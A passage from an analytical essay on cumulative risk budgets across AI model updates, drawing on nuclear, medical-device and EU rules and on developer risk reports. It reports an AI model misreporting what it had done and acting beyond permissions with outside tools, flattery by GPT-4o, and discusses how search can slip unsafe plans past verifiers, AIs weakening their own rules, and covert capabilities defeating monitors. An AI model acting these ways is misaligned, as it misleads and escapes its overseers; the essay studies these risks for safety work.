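If every γ is 1, the original guarantee still holds after any number of changes. An operator can always satisfy the rule by keeping the old plan. If the first plan has a 99.5% chance of safety and the budget requires 99%, the operator can spread the difference evenly over a hundred updates. Each γ must then be about 0.99995, so an update may reduce the chance of finishing safely by about one part in 20,000.

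The proof assumes the planner knows these probabilities. An AI developer has to estimate them, which a version change makes harder. The end of the mission must also stay fixed, so the rule provides no allowance for running the agent longer than planned.

### Five cases

The argument for a reset is weakest when a failure would do irreversible harm to everyone, for example by starting a pandemic that ends civilization, because there would be no later period in which to make up for it. A clean record is also useless as a condition for granting a reset, because people can only consider one if no such failure has happened. The budget for such a harm must cover all developers together for as long as the danger lasts. Five developers with separate 1% budgets could together create a 4.9% risk.

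A yearly allowance makes more sense for recoverable harm. Suppose residents accept a 1% chance per year that the agent cuts off a street's power for an hour. The operator can repair the damage and compensate the residents, who agreed to a yearly rate rather than a lifetime total. The allowance may therefore renew each January but not at each update, since 13 updates in a year, each with a new 1% allowance, would bring that year's risk to 12%. A regional blackout is only partly recoverable, because the grid recovers but people who depended on medical equipment may have died. A lifetime limit is safer for harms like that.

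An update that removes a known danger seems to deserve some credit, but how much depends on whether the ledger already included that danger. If the operator had set aside allowance for ice storms and the new version handles them well, part of that allowance becomes free. But if the developer discovered the danger only last week, after the ledger had left it out, fixing it only lowers the agent's risk to the level everyone had already assumed. The operator must also raise the entries for past versions, so the balance may well be lower after the update than before. Without this distinction, a developer could gain allowance by finding faults in its own earlier work.

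Suppose instead that a new company takes over the grid and brings its own model. It didn't cause any of the earlier risk, and an evidence reset is clearly right, since the old developer's record is almost irrelevant. But the budget should carry over, because it exists to protect the residents, and they are the same people. If a change of supplier reset it, a company could get a new allowance by selling the contract to a subsidiary. The new company can fairly complain that a careless predecessor left it only 0.1%. The residents or their regulator may then decide to accept more risk, but they should do so openly, by increasing the lifetime budget. A separate record for each company would show how much of the budget it had used.

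The hardest case is when the budget runs out just as a safer version becomes available. If human operators can run the grid at least as safely, the agent should stop. If they can't, enforcing the budget strictly by stopping the agent would increase the risk of a blackout. Keeping the old version running would also be worse than installing the update. Over another 500,000 steps, a version with a failure probability of 10^-8 per step adds 0.5% to the total risk, while one with 10^-9 adds 0.05%.

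Control engineers face the same problem when chance disturbances make a safety constraint impossible to meet. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes relaxing the constraint by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible. It leaves limits on a whole mission to future work. For the grid agent, the same principle would mean installing the safer version and recording a total of 1.05%, which is over budget. A regulator can see that excess and ask when it will end. Resetting the total to zero would hide the excess and allow another 1%.

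### How nuclear regulators treat changes to a plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide how much extra risk a power plant may take on when its owner changes the design or the operating rules. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Revision 3, 2018), sets out the NRC's method. Revision 3 was still the latest version in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, in February 2026.

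The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core.

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change meets the risk guideline |
| Below 10^-6 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10^-4 |
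| Above 10^-5 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC calls all these values "indicative" and also requires safety margins, several layers of defense and monitoring after the change. Plant owners don't have to follow the guide and may propose other methods.

The guide separates the three kinds of reset quite well. Years of operation can change the estimate of a plant's risk, because the analysis has to reflect operating experience, but they don't raise the limit. The risk model should ideally include earlier changes, so the reference for the next increase changes as the plant does, but the guideline for the total stays at 10^-4.

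Together, a hundred increases of just under 10^-6 would still use up almost the whole 10^-4, though none of them alone would normally require a calculation of the total. The NRC therefore asks owners to track the cumulative effect of changes and to list, with each application, the effects of earlier submitted changes that the risk model does not yet include. A nuclear plant may take decades to make a hundred such changes, but the grid agent would make them in less than eight years.

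The NRC also says owners should not trade a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. A developer could apply a similar rule to its ledger. The estimated benefit in a rare ice storm is much less certain than the added risk on ordinary days, so the developer should not simply subtract one from the other.

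A proposed rule would let reactor owners approve more changes themselves. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, a change approved this way could add at most 5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 10^-4. The committee broadly supports the rule but warns that owners would get little guidance on how to judge safety margins and layers of defense. It recommends that NRC staff focus on these judgments in early audits.

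These are yearly rates, not lifetime budgets. A reactor at 10^-4 per year for 60 years has a 0.6% chance of core damage, but a hundred such reactors have about a 45% chance of at least one core damage event. The number of reactors changes slowly, so the lifetime figure is easy to calculate. If the number of AI agents doubles every year, a yearly limit for each copy would put almost no limit on the total risk.

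### A rule that sets the account to zero

Zadehnor (2025), in *Regulatory Drift Budget (RDB)*, proposes an explicit reset for medical devices, including diagnostic software. The proposal is worth examining because it states the reset as a formula, but it comes from a single independent researcher, who published it on the online repository Zenodo in November 2025 and tested it only in simulations.

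The device continuously measures W, the distance between the data it now receives and the data from before its approval. A function g(W) converts this distance into a rate of risk, and the account B is the running total of g(W) over time. When B reaches a limit B_reg, the manufacturer must make a change it planned in advance, such as recalibrating the device or retraining its model, and B then returns to zero.

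Zadehnor assumes that the failure rate at any moment is a basic rate plus κg(W), where κ is a constant. Let H be the failure rate added up over time, and H_0 the part due to the basic rate. The paper gives the bound

H ≤ H_0 + κB_reg

and concludes that the probability of failure is at most 1 − e^(−H_0 − κB_reg).

This is correct until the first reset. After that, the account starts again but H doesn't, because it still includes all the earlier risk. Each reset happens only when a full B_reg has been used. After m resets, the correct total is therefore

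H = H_0 + κ(mB_reg + B)

where B is the present balance. The paper's bound thus holds for each period between resets, if H and H_0 also start afresh, but not for the device's lifetime.

In the simulations, software that reads heart traces needed about one intervention a year, and a device with aging optics needed about four. If κB_reg is 0.01, drift adds a risk of about 1% in each period between interventions. Over ten years, the risk from drift alone would be about 10% for the software and 33% for the optical device. Zadehnor calculates an "operational lifetime" by dividing B_reg by the average of g(W), but with resets this is roughly the time until the next intervention.

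For laboratory tests, the proposal also lets the manufacturer measure drift from the most recent reset instead of the original baseline. A slow decline over many periods could then go almost uncounted. The formula also assumes that each intervention leaves the basic rate unchanged, but retraining a model may introduce new faults.

Zadehnor's account is still useful for deciding when to intervene, because it responds to many small deviations that a simple alarm threshold would miss. It could serve as a resettable measure alongside a lifetime total that nobody resets.

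### Rules for carrying the ledger forward

Each new version should start with the balance the old one left, corrected for anything the developer has since learned about past failure rates. This applies even if the developer discards all the old evidence about p, and even if a different company supplies the new version.

An update may free only the allowance that the retired version would have used. Suppose the ledger has set aside enough for n more steps at a failure probability of p_old, and the new version will run those steps at p_new. The update then frees

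n × (p_old − p_new)

With 500,000 steps left and p_old = 8 × 10^-9, the operator has set aside 0.4%. A new version at 2 × 10^-9 needs 0.1%, which frees 0.3%, enough for another 1.5 million steps at the new rate. The developer must use a value of p_new that current evidence supports. Right after an evidence reset, that value may be higher than p_old. If it is, the update frees nothing, and the operator has to shorten the service, find more evidence or ask for a larger budget.

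A yearly allowance should renew only if the harm it covers is recoverable, and only on a date fixed in advance. All the updates in a year then share one allowance.

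## Safety guarantees that survive a change of model

After each update, a developer has to gather new evidence or argue that the old evidence still applies. Much of this work is unnecessary if the guarantee depends on a part of the system that doesn't change with the model. The grid agent's interlock, for example, works the same way whichever model sends the instruction.

### A verifier around the model

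Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of this idea *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid agent, it would predict how power flows after a switch opens.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proposed action or policy against the specification, using the world model's predictions, and supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

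Retraining the AI changes none of these parts as long as the AI only makes proposals. A new model needs no proof of its own if the verifier checks each action before the system carries it out. But if the verifier certifies a whole policy, meaning the rule that turns situations into actions, every new policy needs a new proof.

Suppose the verifier approves only actions with a blackout probability of at most b according to the world model. Let ε be the probability that one of the three fixed parts is wrong in a way that leads to a blackout. Over N steps,

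lifetime risk ≤ Nb + ε

If the grid agent's budget is split as before, Nb takes 0.6% and leaves 0.4% for ε. The formula does not include the number of updates. As with the axioms in Fallenstein's proofs, the developer takes the risk ε only once, for all versions together. But the developer must be 99.6% sure that the world model, the specification and the verifier will all be good enough for the agent's entire service.

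ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds research towards such systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a related plan for vehicles, drones and robots. Large general-purpose models would help describe the surroundings and suggest specifications, but would not control the machine directly. A monitor would watch the learned controller and, if it behaved unsafely, switch to a simpler, verified one. The plan is a research agenda, not yet a working system.

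Researchers have built methods that address parts of this problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on learned world models and related topics. In one, a safety filter corrected the commands of a learned controller on a remote-controlled car. Another method in the review allows a command only if a safe backup maneuver would still be possible afterwards. Its guarantee holds with high probability if disturbances stay within assumed limits.

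An update can still affect the fixed parts if the AI does more than make proposals. Suppose the grid agent's model also reads camera images and reports to the verifier which lines carry ice. Replacing the model then changes the verifier's input, and even a perfect verifier may approve a dangerous instruction if the report is wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore want developers to keep versions of the "contracts" between components and revise them along with the model. These contracts state what each component assumes and should deliver.

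### A proved example with three paths

Sun and colleagues prove a small result of this kind in their work on continual validation. Suppose the software forces every run of an AI onto one of a fixed set of *allowed paths*. Each path ends in a decision that fixed code computes from the data. The AI may choose the path by any method, even after looking at the data, but it computes nothing that enters the decision.

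The procedure that Sun and colleagues call the *any-path rule* rejects a hypothesis whenever at least one allowed path would reject it on the same data. The AI can reject only if the path it follows rejects, so whenever the AI falsely rejects a hypothesis, the any-path rule does too. The any-path rule's error rate is therefore an upper limit on the AI's error rate, whichever model chooses the path, even one that chooses as badly as possible.

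For the grid agent, the corresponding decision might be to reconnect a power line after a storm. Suppose the agent may do this only if one of three fixed tests finds the line sound, and each test wrongly passes 1% of damaged lines. The error rate of the any-path rule depends on how much the tests' mistakes overlap:

| Mistakes of the three tests | Damaged lines that at least one test passes |
|---|---|
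| Always on the same lines | 1% |
| Independent | 2.97% |
| Never on the same line | 3% |

If each of K paths has an error rate of a, their combined error rate is at most Ka, and Sun and colleagues show that some sets of paths reach this limit. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% no matter which model chooses, the developer could tighten each test until it passes at most a third of 1% of damaged lines.

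The stricter tests also reject more sound lines. Suppose each test produces a score with a bell-shaped distribution, and sound lines score three standard deviations higher than damaged ones on average. A test with the 1% limit passes 75% of sound lines, while the stricter test passes 61%. An agent that always used the same test would therefore leave 39% of sound lines disconnected instead of 25%, even though its real error rate would be a third of what the guarantee allows. A model that found a passing test whenever one existed could reconnect up to 94% of sound lines if the scores are independent. A better model can therefore still be more useful, but it is limited to the three existing tests.

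The developer can avoid tightening the tests by making the model choose before it receives any measurements. Sun and colleagues prove that the error rate then stays at 1%, provided the model chooses using information that is independent of the tests' data and of any randomness in the tests. However, the model can no longer adapt its choice to the measurements.

This approach can greatly reduce testing. In the experiment with the drug analyst, only one path could declare two drugs equivalent, so the validator ran that path's code without calling the language model. Each validation covered about 447 million simulated studies and typically took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Later changes to the model or prompt need no further simulation as long as the paths stay the same, even if a provider changes the model without telling anyone.

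Suppose one certificate for a fixed set of paths could replace separate tests of 124 versions of the grid agent. With the earlier bound of 10^-9 and a 0.4% allowance for certificate errors, the certificate would require 5.5 billion trials without a failure, while the separate tests would require about 1.7 trillion in total.

However, the single certificate would have to hold for every type of situation, not just on average, because a new model's instructions may change the demand profile by bringing the grid into dangerous states more often. In the earlier storm example, the average failure probability was 2 × 10^-9, but the rate during storms was 10^-6. A guarantee that covers every model would have to be based on the storm rate to be safe.

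The result also applies only to one decision on one set of data. If the agent retested a damaged line every five minutes with new measurements, it would run twelve tests an hour. With a 1% error rate per test and independent results, the chance of at least one wrong reconnection in that hour would be 11.4%.

### World models and specifications that age

Over several years, home batteries and new data centers may change how a region's electricity demand responds when voltage falls. The verifier's proofs would then describe the grid as it used to be, even though nobody had altered the system. Wang and colleagues point out that a good fit to past data provides no direct evidence about changed conditions.

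Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the world model and reality assign to any one event at a given step. If the world model gives an action a harm probability of b, the true probability is at most b + d. Sun and colleagues use the same inequality to show how far their guarantee extends to data that differ from the simulations. With b = 10^-9, a difference of one in a million raises the bound about a thousandfold. Nobody can check a model of a power grid to one part in a billion. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, because d also includes disagreements about harmless events. A developer could make the world model pessimistic, but then the verifier would block more of the useful actions.

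The operator can check whether a world model is outdated by comparing its predictions with what happens. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which differences between the two revealed unexpected forces on a quadcopter. They warn that a large difference may also come from a faulty sensor or an attack, and that a small one does not prove safety.

Specifications can also become outdated. In Lanotte's hospital example, the deadline for responding to a low-oxygen alarm may have suited an earlier group of patients, staffing level or set of sensors. If staff keep missing it, the monitoring program cannot determine whether the rule is outdated or care has worsened. An AI with complete freedom to rewrite the rule could eliminate the violations by weakening it.

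Lanotte therefore divides each rule into a protected part and an adaptable part. The rule applies whenever the protected trigger *or* the adaptable one occurs, and it requires the protected response *and* the adaptable one. An AI can propose further triggers and requirements but cannot remove the protected ones. The deadline must stay within limits the designers chose. Each alarm remains subject to the rule in force when it went off, so a looser rule adopted later cannot turn a missed response into a success.

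The verifier enforces only what the designers wrote into the specification. Wang and colleagues note that a robot's specification may count collisions but ignore excessive force, spills and dropped objects. An omission may also be harmless until the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the grid agent's specification covers only its own region. Early versions cannot plan beyond that region, but a later version learns to keep it stable by drawing so much power from a neighboring grid that the neighboring grid fails. The verifier would approve this plan because it violates nothing in the specification.

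If the chance of such a plan rises from 10^-12 to 10^-7 per step, the risk over a million steps rises from 0.0001% to 9.5%, even though the verifier still works as designed. As a partial remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest that every update declare which inputs its decisions use and that the software enforce this declaration. Reviewers would then know when to add test scenarios, but this does not help if a more capable model finds a new use for the same inputs and actions.

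### More search against the same verifier

Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in a million. If an AI submits k different unsafe proposals and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^k

| Unsafe proposals submitted | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

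The AI need not intend any harm. Wang and colleagues describe how a planner that searches for the best plan tends to choose one that its world model overrates. If many plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9. A world model can therefore be accurate on average over all plans and still be badly wrong about the ones the planner selects.

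A lifetime budget has to account for this search. If the developer sets aside 0.4% for the verifier's mistakes, and every unsafe proposal that passes could cause a blackout, the allowance covers 4,000 unsafe proposals, including those the verifier rejects. If the grid agent submits one proposal per step and 1% of them are unsafe, it reaches that limit in nearly four years, but an update that lets it submit 100 proposals per step shortens this to two weeks. Giving the same model more time to search can therefore invalidate the guarantee.

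With three allowed paths, extra search on the same data gains nothing, because the any-path rule already includes all three. A verifier that accepts only correct proofs also resists search, but only as far as its world model and specification are correct, and a stronger search may find situations in which they are wrong. The guarantee is therefore more fragile for free-form proposals than for a short list of paths, although a better model could help most with free-form proposals.

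### Evidence about renewed guarantees

Wang and colleagues searched work available through September 2026 and found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically re-certify a system whose world model keeps changing. Most of the monitoring and intervention studies they examined tested a single detector, controller switch or release rather than a series of updates. Studies of continual learning do measure whether a model forgets earlier tasks, but a good task score does not show that the model is still safe. The review is not exhaustive and may have missed some work.

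They also explain how changing one part of a system can invalidate the evidence for another. A new world model may make the margins of an old safety filter too small, and a new sensor or software version may change how quickly the system can respond. They therefore recommend certifying the model, monitor, controller and safety rules together, and revisiting every claim that a change affects.

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the old and new versions at each release on a fixed set of tests and on newly discovered hazards, with pass marks chosen in advance. The new version would then run in a trial without full authority. If the trial went badly, the developer would stop further learning, restore the old version or restrict where the system operates. A return to the old version would count as successful only if the entire earlier combination worked again within a set time. Wang and colleagues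 present these steps as recommendations that nobody has yet validated across the field.

### Which changes need a new certificate

Sun and colleagues sort updates by the evidence each one needs. The table applies their classification to the grid agent and adds changes in search, the surroundings and the fixed parts.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt, with the same enforced paths | Nothing new |
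| New reason to hand a decision to a human operator | Nothing new, if the operator can take over in time |
| Rewritten code that should give identical decisions | A proof that it does, or a new test |
| More proposals per step | A new calculation of how many unsafe ones may pass |
| New path, input, tool or kind of action | New test scenarios, a review of the specification and a new certificate |
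| New world model, specification or verifier | Full re-certification |
| Changed surroundings, with the same system | A check of the world model, then re-certification if it no longer fits |

The condition on human operators matters because doing nothing can also cause a blackout. In a drug study, the analyst can defer to an expert without risking a false approval of its own, but a grid may need an instruction within minutes.

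A system can keep its certificate after a change of model only if its software confines the new model to the certified paths. An agent that writes and runs its own code has no fixed list of paths, so replacing its model requires full re-certification unless a separate verifier checks its actions.

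## What laws and company policies require after an update

Sun and colleagues require a new certificate when their proof no longer covers the updated system. Most regulators and AI developers instead consider whether the developer planned the change in advance or whether it made the system more capable. Their rules differ in how much of the old assessment the developer must repeat, and few require anyone to add up the risk across updates.

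### Medical devices and planned changes

A company that sells software for reading heart traces in the United States normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. That soon becomes impractical if the company retrains the software every few months. The agency therefore lets companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its latest final guidance on AI devices, the plan has three parts:

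- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software to read traces from a new brand of recorder;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the pass marks;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make each listed change without another submission, as long as it follows the method and the new version passes. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use. The device must also keep its intended use, so the heart software could not start diagnosing lung disease under the plan. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

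The FDA reviews a range of future versions at once, somewhat as a single certificate covers every model that stays on a fixed set of paths. But the plan contains no proof about those versions. The company tests them later and judges the results itself.

Under the guidance, the assessment should compare the device with each change against the device with no changes, and describe the combined effect of all the changes. If a company presents a new device as substantially equivalent to an older one, the law behind these plans allows it to compare the new device only with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed under a plan. These rules offer some protection against bio-creep within a plan, but they don't prevent it over a series of products, because each newly cleared device can become the reference for the next.

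A plan of this kind works only for changes that someone can describe in advance, such as retraining on more data of the same type. It hardly applies to replacing the model with a new general-purpose one whose abilities nobody knows yet.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats AI that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply as high-risk, so the grid agent would probably count as high-risk. Before the agent enters service, its developer must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The developer must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the developer did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

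For systems that keep learning while in use, the Act exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and documented in the original assessment. Monthly retraining on new weather data could qualify, but giving the agent control of the power lines to a neighboring country probably would not, unless the developer had planned for it from the start.

An unplanned change does not automatically count as substantial. If the developer swaps the model and concludes that the agent still complies, the agent does not need a new assessment. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no failure probability, so the developer has a lot of room for judgment. If a swap made blackouts ten times as likely but still very rare, the developer could honestly report that nothing relevant had changed.

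These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update can therefore bring an old system under the rules for the first time, which gives its developer a reason to call the update minor.

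### The code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and has a more useful list of triggers than the rules for high-risk systems.

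The code requires developers to carry out lighter evaluations, which can be fully automatic, at trigger points they choose. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, the number of users, the computation a model uses to answer, or its tools and permissions. Under Measure 1.2, developers must also carry out a full assessment before release and whenever Measure 7.6 requires it. In a full assessment, they identify the risks, analyze them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not. Developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

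Measure 7.6 applies when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the original argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that show the old tests to be misleading. These cover nearly everything that can change the q_i or the w_i, including unintended changes. A developer that makes a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

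The code separately requires developers to review their safety framework, the document that contains their risk limits and procedures, at least once a year. The review covers whether the rules are adequate and whether the company follows them. It does not replace testing the current models.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update and the evaluation by independent outsiders if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, score no higher than the reference on simple tests of dangerous capabilities, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The developer may ignore very small increases. The reference model must have been through a full assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and the developer must have no good reason to think that model's risk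 is unacceptable.

Developers seem able to chain such comparisons, because the code does not tie them to one permanent reference. If model B is similarly safe to model A and has completed its own assessment, model C may be compared with B. Increases in risk that each count as negligible could then add up, as in bio-creep. The full assessments before each release should stop this once the risk reaches the developer's own limit for acceptable risk, but until then the risk can grow step by step without review by outside evaluators. Requiring every model to match the first reference as well would prevent most of this growth.

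### What developers count as a new assessment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to bring out the model's full abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. It also admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the policy's sixfold safety margin, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods.

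Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* covering all its deployed models every three to six months. When it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the risk. Anthropic refined the requirement for these discussions in version 3.3, in May 2026. At the grid agent's pace, three to six new versions would enter service between reports.

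Assessing the whole company at regular intervals covers models that only employees use, as well as slow changes in which no single release is large enough to trigger an assessment. The August 2026 report, for example, includes "Model 2", an unreleased internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In a progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessment much more promising for judging misalignment risk than the usual practice of assessing one model on the day of its public release.

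A periodic report can also correct earlier risk ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of that report from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that two of the report's four risk ratings had risen since the previous one, although neither went above "low". Anthropic had also retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) had left a gap for eleven months. This resembles the grid engineers' discovery of the missing ice storms. A lifetime ledger would have to raise the entries for all eleven months, while a new rating mainly describes the risk from now on.

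The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by its existing safeguards report. Examples are a new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update, and a new feature that makes the old report inapplicable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released to the public. Later versions of the model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Early editions of both frameworks also had triggers based on effective compute, set at a twofold increase for OpenAI and a sixfold increase for Google DeepMind.

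These triggers mostly respond to capability gains. That makes sense for risks such as help with biological weapons, where a weak model can do little harm. But an update can also raise the failure probability by making a system worse. The GPT-4o version that flattered its users was not much more capable than the one before, and the three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude less capable. A rule based on capability gains would not clearly have required a new assessment for any of these changes. For the grid agent, where the main danger is an ordinary mistake, such a rule would miss many of the worst updates.

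### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Laws and policies have often used training compute as a trigger because it is a single number that developers know before they release a model. In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that training compute is a weaker guide to capability than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training.

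Suppose training methods become six times as efficient every year and a developer never uses more computation than it does now. Its effective compute then grows fourfold in about nine months, so the 2023 rule would require new tests. Its physical compute doesn't grow, so a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would never apply to it, however capable its models became.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish warned that a limit of 10^26 training operations misses some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for regulating large developers. At the assumed rate of progress, this tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of improvements in algorithms. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would still miss gains from new tools or from giving a finished model more computing time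 per task.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so two versions with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do and how often they misbehave.

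A better trigger would combine a capability test with a list of changes like the one in Measure 7.6. But capability tests are getting harder to rely on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly difficult to measure. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the next version cannot score much higher, even if it is far more capable.

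### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from the previous version in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

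Under a rule based only on capability, this update would have counted as progress. The comparison worked because both faults were common enough to show up in tests. They are also plausible warning signs of worse failures, since an agent that exceeds its permissions more often will probably also attempt dangerous actions more often. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and other results looked good. It seems to have kept that promise here, despite the considerable sacrifice involved.

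It is less clear how large a decline OpenAI would accept. Outsiders know that this one was too large, but not whether ten smaller ones in a row would have passed. Cancelling a release also doesn't end the model's exposure if employees keep using it, so a lifetime ledger would need entries for both internal and external use. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model is inside the company or with users.

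Anthropic has since gone further. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause means fewer draws of p for public users, though new versions may continue to appear inside the company.

### When limited capability is the main argument

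Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

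METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers with more access might have found better evidence for the safeguards, or more problems with them.

An argument from limited capability tends to weaken with every update that improves the models. Let m be the probability that a version has dangerous hidden goals, and c the probability that it could cause a catastrophe if it did. The risk is then m × c. Suppose the evidence shows only that m is at most 10% and c is at most 0.1%, so the risk is at most 0.01%. If the next model is capable enough to raise c to 10%, the limit on the risk rises to 1%, even though nothing about the model's goals has changed. To get back to 0.01%, the developer would have to show that m is at most 0.1%, and METR found that kind of evidence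 lacking.

A clean record helps very little here. If the earlier models could not have caused a catastrophe, their record would be clean whatever their goals were. Their years of safe operation provide evidence about c, which the update has changed, but almost none about m.

METR used the same argument a year earlier in its review of Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It thought the model might be misaligned in ways the tests would not reveal, but judged the risk low partly because the model's capabilities were limited. The conclusion was the same in 2026, but the models were much more capable, so METR could not simply reuse its earlier finding.

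Several parts of Anthropic's case also depend on limited capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting without leaving visible traces. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. One new ability could therefore defeat both the tests and the monitors. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly with scale.

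Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has seen in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true, because the earlier one is about a single version and the announcement is about a series of them. Statements about a series are more useful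 for tracking risk that builds up over many updates.

### State laws in the US

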